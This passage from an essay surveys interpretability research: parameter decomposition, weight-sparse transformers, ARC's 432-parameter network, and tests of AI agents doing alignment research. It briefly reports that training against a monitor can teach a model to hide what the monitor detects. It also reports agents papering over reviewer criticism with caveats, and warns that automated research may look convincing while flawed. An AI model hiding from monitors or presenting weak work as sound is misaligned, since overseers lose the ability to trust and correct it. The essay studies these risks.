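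In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai at the University of Florida reached much larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). They tied each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations and trained the parts to reproduce that matrix's own output, whereas VPD uses only the output of the whole model. To test whether the parts were interpretable, they gave a language model four texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing is right 20 percent of the time. On one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62 percent of the time for their parts and 20 percent for VPD's. On one matrix from Qwen-3-8B, the figures were 57 and 22 percent.

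If these results hold up, VPD wasn't ready to be applied at scale after all. But they come from a rival team that tested VPD on single matrices, while its designers decomposed the matrices in all of a model's layers together. Cao and colleagues also dropped the rule that unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. VPD's designers consider this rule the most important protection, and dropping it was part of how Cao and colleagues reached a larger model.

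| Date | Method | Authors | Largest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | APD | 5 | Toy models |
| June 2025 | SPD | 3 | Slightly larger toy models |
| April 2026 | VPD | 8 | All four layers of a model with 67 million parameters |
| July 2026 | Targeted decomposition | 2 | Two memorised phrases in a 12-layer model |
| September 2026 | Decomposition tied to activations | 3 | All 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, and single matrices of larger models |

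### Training a network to be readable

Another way to get simple parts is to train a network that has them from the start. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to everything it can. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models that lack nearly all these connections, using Python code as the training data. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until the sparsest models had only about one weight in a thousand left.

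They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which the model uses to choose the closing mark. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

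The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One sparse model works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. This method should fail on long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so studying the sparse model may have revealed something about how ordinary models count brackets.

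Leo Gao, who was also first author of OpenAI's 2024 SAE study, compares these circuits with the one that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 for choosing between Mary and John. That circuit has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, where a channel is one of the numbers a head works with. It doesn't explain the MLPs. The sparse models handle behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, a ratio of nearly 280 to 1.

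Gao acknowledges that the new models were built to be readable, while Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing model. He guesses that his team's techniques can be extended to existing models. The two circuits are also measured in different units. Wang and colleagues counted whole heads, and some channels in those heads may have nothing to do with the task. The OpenAI team made a fairer comparison between sparse and ordinary models that predict code equally well. Using the same tasks and search method, they found circuits about 16 times smaller in the sparse models.

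Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team doubts that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones. To get around this, it trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer model.

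*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up paper, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. This supports the idea that sparse training makes a model easier to understand in general, not only on 20 chosen tasks.

### Explaining 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has asked for a much more complete explanation of much smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has failed to fully understand the next largest it has seriously studied, which has 432.

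ARC has an unusually exact definition of an explanation. A researcher explains a model by estimating its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. If running the model on random examples gives a more accurate estimate with the same amount of computing, she hasn't explained enough.

The simplest case ARC describes is a network with 10 parameters that reads two numbers and picks the smaller. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the sign is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network picks the wrong number only when the inputs are almost equal. It should therefore make a mistake about once in 2π × 2,048 (roughly 13,000) tries, which is very close to the measured error rate. Random testing would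 need tens of thousands of examples to estimate that rate as accurately.

The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One approximately stores the largest positive number seen before the latest one. They used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the original network are too densely connected to interpret this way, and the errors in the researchers' approximations build up. The researchers would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the original network's accuracy as well as random testing does.

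VPD's language model is about 155,000 times as large as this network, but VPD's designers aren't necessarily further ahead. They can identify the parts that matter for a given text, whereas ARC wants to derive how well the whole model performs. By ARC's standard, nobody is close to understanding any language model. That standard may be too strict for practical use. ARC also says its approach may not count as interpretability, because an algorithm would produce the estimates and people may not be able to read them. But the standard gives researchers a way to score an explanation, which they lack when they argue over what a feature is.

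### Two theories from other fields

Timaeus, a nonprofit, uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms in a network during training. The theory measures how many settings of the weights perform almost as well as the best one. If a network has a single weight, w, and its error is w², the weight must stay between −0.01 and 0.01 to keep the error below 0.0001. If the error is w⁴ instead, the weight can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The range of good settings is proportional to the square root of the permitted error in the first case and to its fourth root in the second. These exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the learning coefficients. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler, because its weights don't have to be set as precisely.

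Researchers can estimate this number throughout training to look for stages in which a network's structure changes. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues did this in 2024 with a two-layer transformer of about 3 million parameters. The transformer first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The method is good at showing when a network changed, but researchers need other tools to find out what it learned.

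Simplex, a research group founded by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, uses computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what an ideal predictor has to remember. Suppose a machine with three hidden states produces a stream of symbols. Someone predicting the next symbol can keep track of how likely the machine is to be in each state. Those three probabilities add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle. A corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre means all three are equally likely. Each new symbol moves the point, and for some machines the possible points form a fractal.

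In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on such a stream and used only a linear map to find the predicted fractal in its activations. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a latent, because the theory predicted the whole shape before anyone looked. The theory also explains why a model might use circles or other shapes instead of single directions. But the researchers could calculate the shape only because they had built the hidden machine, and nobody knows the corresponding machine for ordinary English.

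### How the groups worked

Parameter decomposition comes closest to Soares's picture of a researcher who withdraws for several years to rebuild the concepts, though none of this work looks much like that. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey worked on every step from APD to VPD, and they continued after moving from Apollo Research to Goodfire. Sharkey had been working on SAEs since 2022. Parameter decomposition then took 15 months to get from toy models to all the layers of a small language model.

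The larger field helped the founders of parameter decomposition before they began, by finding out sooner what was wrong with the old concepts. Braun and colleagues justified their new approach by listing faults in SAEs. Other people, including Chanin and Engels, who both seem to have been newcomers, had reported several of these faults in 2024.

More people also helped once the framework existed. Of VPD's eight authors, four worked at Goodfire, three came from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and one was independent. Their contribution statement credits six of them with ideas for the method. Others developed a way of grouping the parts, or trained transcoders for comparison. Outsiders contributed too. Casper Christensen, on a research fellowship, worked on *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which extended SPD to small transformers within five months of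 SPD's release. This supports the commenter who told Soares that many people can improve a framework once somebody has invented it, though some of these people were still working out the framework's concepts.

It's harder to tell whether running several programmes at once made any of them faster. The groups talked to each other. Olah corresponded at length with the VPD team, Sharkey and Bushnaq discussed sparse models with OpenAI's team, and Sharkey commented on ARC's post. But each programme has its own standard of success, so a result in one rarely counts as progress in another. The main benefit so far is having other approaches to fall back on if one fails. Parameter decomposition might work at the scale of the best models even if sparse training never does.

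Tools from the larger field have been useful. Cao and colleagues built their method on a technique for training SAEs and showed that a transcoder can be treated as a special case of parameter decomposition. They also tested their method on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and recovered parts of the weights that perform several of its known functions. ARC's problem depends much less on such tools. A 432-parameter network runs on any laptop, so a lack of computing power can't have kept ARC from explaining it.

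## Were these questions slow because they are serial, or for other reasons?

ARC's failure to explain its 432-parameter network fits the serial-time view, on which the researchers need a new idea and new ideas take years of connected thought. But other explanations also fit the slow progress on foundations, and what a funder should do depends on which is right.

| Explanation | Would more people help? | Would more years help? |
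|---|---|---|
| Forming concepts is serial | Hardly | Yes |
| Too few people tried | Yes, if they work on foundations | Yes, but slowly |
| Nothing killed the bad ideas | Only if some of them build better tests | Only if somebody builds better tests |
| Full understanding is unattainable | No | No |
| It is too early to tell | Nobody knows yet | Yes, by showing which explanation is right |

Several of these could be true at once, since different questions may have been slow for different reasons.

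### Is forming concepts serial?

Nobody can divide a question like "what is a feature?" among researchers in advance, because that requires knowing the parts of the answer, which is nearly the same as having the answer. New concepts also tend to come from the failures of old ones. Researchers needed the idea of superposition before they had a good reason to train SAEs on language models, and they had to find the faults in SAEs before some of them turned to splitting up weights. These steps took from September 2022 to January 2025.

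If this explanation is right, foundational progress should have continued at its old pace after the newcomers arrived, and most of it should have come from a few people who stayed with a problem for years. That is partly what happened. Definitions of a feature haven't converged since 2020, and the same three people worked on every step from APD to VPD. But several teams gathered evidence against the old concepts in parallel, and none had to wait for the others. Chanin's team described absorption, Engels's team found circular features, and Paulo and Belrose showed that latents depend on the seed.

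Adding people can also speed up steps that depend on one another. If each step needs a lucky idea, more people looking for it should find it sooner, even though the steps still happen in order. Adding people fails to help only if a step takes the same time however many people work on it, and the near-simultaneous SAE results of 2023 are only weak evidence that steps work this way.

### Did too few people try?

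Most of the newcomers worked on SAEs and circuits, so foundational questions may have received little extra labour. Suppose the number of people working on foundations rose from 10 to 12 while the field grew from 57 to 122. Even with λ at 1, foundational work would go only 20 percent faster, and a five-year question would still take more than four years. An observer who knew only that the field had doubled would wrongly conclude that extra people don't help. The 10 and the 12 are invented, but the real numbers may not be much larger, since the papers on parameter decomposition have two to eight authors each.

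Google DeepMind's interpretability team sees nearly the opposite imbalance. It expects curiosity-driven basic science to be over-represented relative to its value, because many researchers find it the most appealing work. But it says it is "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. There may be too much basic science and too little work on foundations at the same time. For example, someone who uses SAEs to study how a model recognises song lyrics is doing basic science, but may never ask whether latents are the right units.

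Growth could even make a field's foundations harder to change. In 2021, Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers in "Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science". *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades* summarises their argument that as investment in a field rises to high levels, progress doesn't rise in proportion, new papers make less of an impression, and the canon (the work that everyone already accepts) becomes harder to challenge. If this happened in interpretability, the newcomers slowed foundational work.

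The immunologist writes that the number of papers in most disciplines grew about 16-fold in fifty years. The number of interpretability preprints grew about 19-fold in five years, but it was still only 657 in 2025, which is small for a scientific field. Researchers also still challenged the canon. Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority just 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, which would be unlikely in a field that had become rigid.

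### Do small teams have better ideas?

Team size may matter as well as the size of the field. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The 2019 *Nature* version covers 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

Their measure of disruption depends on how later authors cite a paper. If they cite it without the work it built on, it has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably developed the older work further. Let A be the number of later papers that cite only the paper, B the number that cite it together with at least one of its references, and C the number that cite only its references. Then

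disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

The score runs from −1 to 1. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the most cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Some of the effect reflects the kinds of research that large teams do, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same authors in teams of different sizes and accounted for the content of the papers.

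*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) argued that the result comes mostly from the length of reference lists. For example, suppose 100 later papers cite a paper that has 20 references. Each reference is also cited by four of those 100 papers, a different four each time, and by no other papers. Then 80 papers cite the original together with one of its references and 20 cite it alone, so its disruption score is −0.6. If the original had listed only five of those references, 20 papers would cite it together with a reference and 80 would cite it alone. Its score would then be +0.6, even though its ideas would be the same.

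Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their disruption scores. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It identified Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs better than the old measure did, and larger teams were more disruptive on it too.

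In the example, the new measure gives 0.92 for either list, because 96 of the 100 later papers leave out any particular reference. That seems too high for a paper that 80 of the 100 cite alongside its sources. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) similarly object that the new measure counts developing work as disruptive. They report that larger teams still produce more strongly developmental work after controlling for reference list length. Wu is defending his own earlier finding, but the example suggests that each side has found a real fault in the other's measure.

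Until researchers agree on whether the effect is positive or negative, we can't infer much from it about interpretability. Wu and colleagues also found exceptions in engineering and computing. They attributed these to their data, which cover journals, whereas people in those fields publish mostly at conferences, as machine-learning researchers do. Even if the original finding holds, it wouldn't show that adding people is useless, because a field can grow by adding small teams. It would be a reason to fund many small groups, although in Wu and colleagues' data the small teams that thanked major government funders were no more disruptive than large ones.

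### What kills a bad idea?

People who try to make AI models more capable test their ideas on public benchmarks and soon drop those that don't raise the score. In *Understanding deep learning isn't a leaderboard sport*, Zach Furman argues that interpretability researchers have picked up the fast, loose habits of this work without benchmarks to correct their mistakes. He lists three methods that became fashionable and then stalled when follow-up studies exposed their weaknesses: saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer), the study of single neurons, and SAEs. He admits in a footnote that this is a bit harsh, at least on SAEs.

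Furman's best example comes from neuroscience. Researchers studied the 6502, a microprocessor that engineers fully understand, using standard methods for studying brains, such as disabling parts to see what stops working. They produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works. Ten times as many researchers using the same methods would presumably have produced more accounts of the same kind.

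If a lack of feedback slowed the field, researchers should answer a question quickly once somebody has a test for it, even if few people work on it. This fits what happened quite well. A handful of people learned in a few months how SAEs compare with simple probes, and a few counterexamples refuted the claim that every feature is a single direction. Nobody has an experiment that could settle the definition of a feature, and there has been no progress on that question.

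A defender of the serial-time view would say this gets the causes backwards. Perhaps a question becomes testable only after somebody has found the right concepts, so the tests are missing because the conceptual work is slow. ARC's experience supports the defender, since it has an exact way to score an explanation and is still stuck.

One reader suggested that researchers test their methods on models whose workings they know in advance. The respondent, apparently Furman, welcomed the idea but pointed out a dilemma. Researchers can't be sure that a model trained in a realistic way learned the intended algorithm, and a model forced to learn it may no longer resemble the models they care about. Such benchmarks would help, but researchers couldn't trust them as much as they trust a score for writing working code.

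### Pragmatic or ambitious interpretability?

Because feedback is scarce, Google DeepMind now favours pragmatic interpretability, which means solving particular safety problems with whatever method works. It doesn't rule out fully reverse-engineering a network, but thinks that goal is still far out of reach. It advises researchers to explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a proxy task that could confirm what they've found, and move on if they can't find one. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of this research to do.

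If forming a concept takes years, most people who follow this advice will give up too early. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which Google DeepMind cites as unusually good at exploration, supervised a project that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers explored for a month or two before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant character. The project might have failed if they had insisted on a proxy task from the start. This is a good reason not to take two weeks too literally, but a month or two is much closer to two weeks than to 25 years.

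In the comments on the essay, a critic whom other commenters call Richard argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and that they might not have got far if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small steps, which can also substantially reduce the risk from AI. They disagree mainly about whether safety requires the kind of work that Soares calls serial, and even a perfect measurement of λ in interpretability wouldn't settle that.

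Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing for himself, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He thinks good feedback already exists. For example, researchers could write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to simulate the feature's activations, put the simulated activations into the model and check whether it performs as well as before. They could test a circuit by changing everything that shouldn't matter if their explanation is right. But every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics he knows of.

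A test that everything fails doesn't show which of two failures is closer to success, so researchers use weaker tests. Gao would measure progress by the strictest test researchers can pass. But he thinks a researcher who passes a stricter test may end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, and that nobody wants to write that paper. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour. If he's right, more people or more years won't help much until the field rewards rigour more. The 20-month wait for Miller and colleagues' inexpensive check of the IOI circuit's faithfulness score is consistent with this.

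The commenter who gave the strongest support for the ambitious side under Gao's post argued that pragmatic tools are limited because using a monitor to decide how to train a model also teaches it to hide whatever the monitor detects. The commenter thought that full understanding might hold up better, and that the field should call a research programme promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, much of the work that looks disappointing today is still on schedule.

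### Can anyone fully understand a network?

Another commenter under Gao's post doubted that the ambitious goal is possible at all. The commenter argued that a large model has absorbed too much of the world's detail for a person to hold in her head. Taking one question at a time, with no time limit, doesn't remove the problem, because to be certain of her answer she still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. She could settle for a good but uncertain argument, but even that is hard, for instance when backup heads take over from the ones she has switched off. The commenter also asked why a project that settles for less than certainty should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

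If this is right, each new method should explain the tidy part of a network and leave a messy remainder that never disappears. Google DeepMind describes current results similarly. It thinks networks have some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of increasingly messy rules that also affect performance. It thinks researchers have made little progress on those rules. ARC's partly explained network fits this description on a tiny scale.

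Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the necessary data are out of reach, since researchers can measure every number in a network as often as they like. But it doesn't show that a short explanation exists, just as having a complete telephone directory doesn't mean there is a theory that predicts the numbers in it.

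There is some evidence against a permanent remainder. According to Google DeepMind, larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in their error, so at least part of the remainder was structure nobody had found yet. OpenAI's sparse models also show that training can make a network much easier to understand. Some foundational questions don't depend on full understanding. Researchers could agree on what a feature is without ever listing all the features in Claude, so the limits of understanding can't explain why they still haven't settled on a definition.

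### Is three years too short?

Three years of rapid growth is too short to show whether adding people speeds up work on a question that takes ten years, let alone one of Soares's 25-year chunks. If the deepest questions take that long, then on every view, we should expect them to still be open in 2025.

Researchers may also take time to accept good answers. Wu and colleagues measured how long after publication papers received their main burst of citations. On their index of delay, papers by one or two authors scored four times as high as papers by ten. That may be partly why parameter decomposition and ARC's definition of an explanation, both recent, haven't yet spread beyond the small groups.

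It is reasonable to wait longer before judging the serial-time view, but if its defenders can always ask for more time, no evidence can count against it. A defender who thinks three years is too short should say how long would be enough. The commenter's ten years would be a fair choice, which would run from 2023 to 2033. Researchers did make progress on some questions within three years, including whether SAEs find a network's own units, so not every foundational question takes decades.

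### AI agents on problems with a score

AI agents offer a second test that doesn't require waiting until 2033. A laboratory can start hundreds of them in an afternoon, which adds research labour without adding years. Agents should speed up foundational work if it has been slow for lack of researchers, but if the work is serial, they should help only to the extent that they think faster than people.

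In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from three to five benchmarks. It then posted its code and results for the others to build on. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

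The agents improved the scores on all ten problems, and their best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, because each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the same money pays for many more attempts by agents.

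This shows how well research divides when everyone is measured by the same score. Sharing results seemed to help. In a test on flattery, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's posts and 17.1 percent when they couldn't, though each figure comes from a single run. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare five agents with fifty, so the study doesn't give a value for λ.

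The agents also concentrated on similar methods, much as people concentrated on SAEs. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach they had found in the literature. Scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, so this concentration did no visible harm here. It could do more harm in a search for new concepts, where the popular approach may need replacing.

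### AI agents on open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two questions that don't come with a score, each the central question of an unpublished conference paper. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect changes in the kind of data that a model for tables receives. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing for a conference.

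The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper about why such a detector couldn't work. AI reviewers kept telling the agents that their papers weren't good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

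Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of labour didn't hold them back. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several extra weeks would only have produced longer papers with the same faults. The agents seem to have lacked judgment about when an idea was worth keeping, a problem that neither more labour nor more serial time fixes.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But when they repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures. They plan further tests with stronger models, which may do better.

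### What if agents think faster?

Agents could also shorten serial work. In Soares's toy model, each long chunk takes 25 years because a person can't think any faster. Suppose 20 of those years are spent thinking and five are spent waiting for experiments. An agent that thinks ten times as fast would finish in seven years without other agents' help. An agent that thinks a hundred times as fast would need 5.2 years, nearly all of it waiting. If agents become this fast, they could answer foundational questions quickly even though the serial-time view was right about people.

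The wait in Soares's slower mechanism, in which a field's students have to grow up and see the problem afresh, might shrink even more, because a new copy of a model can start with no memory of the approach that failed. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could start such copies and rarely used them to begin again. They also stopped early, even though they could read and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If an agent settles on a weak idea after five hours, reaching that idea sooner helps little.

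Waiting times could also grow. Chen and colleagues were able to try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but they expect some failures to show up only when a model works on a task for days.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that on vague tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Deciding what a feature is would be such a task. No benchmark could expose a bad definition, so people would have to check the agents' answers, and careful checking is slow. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days and required an expert on the question.
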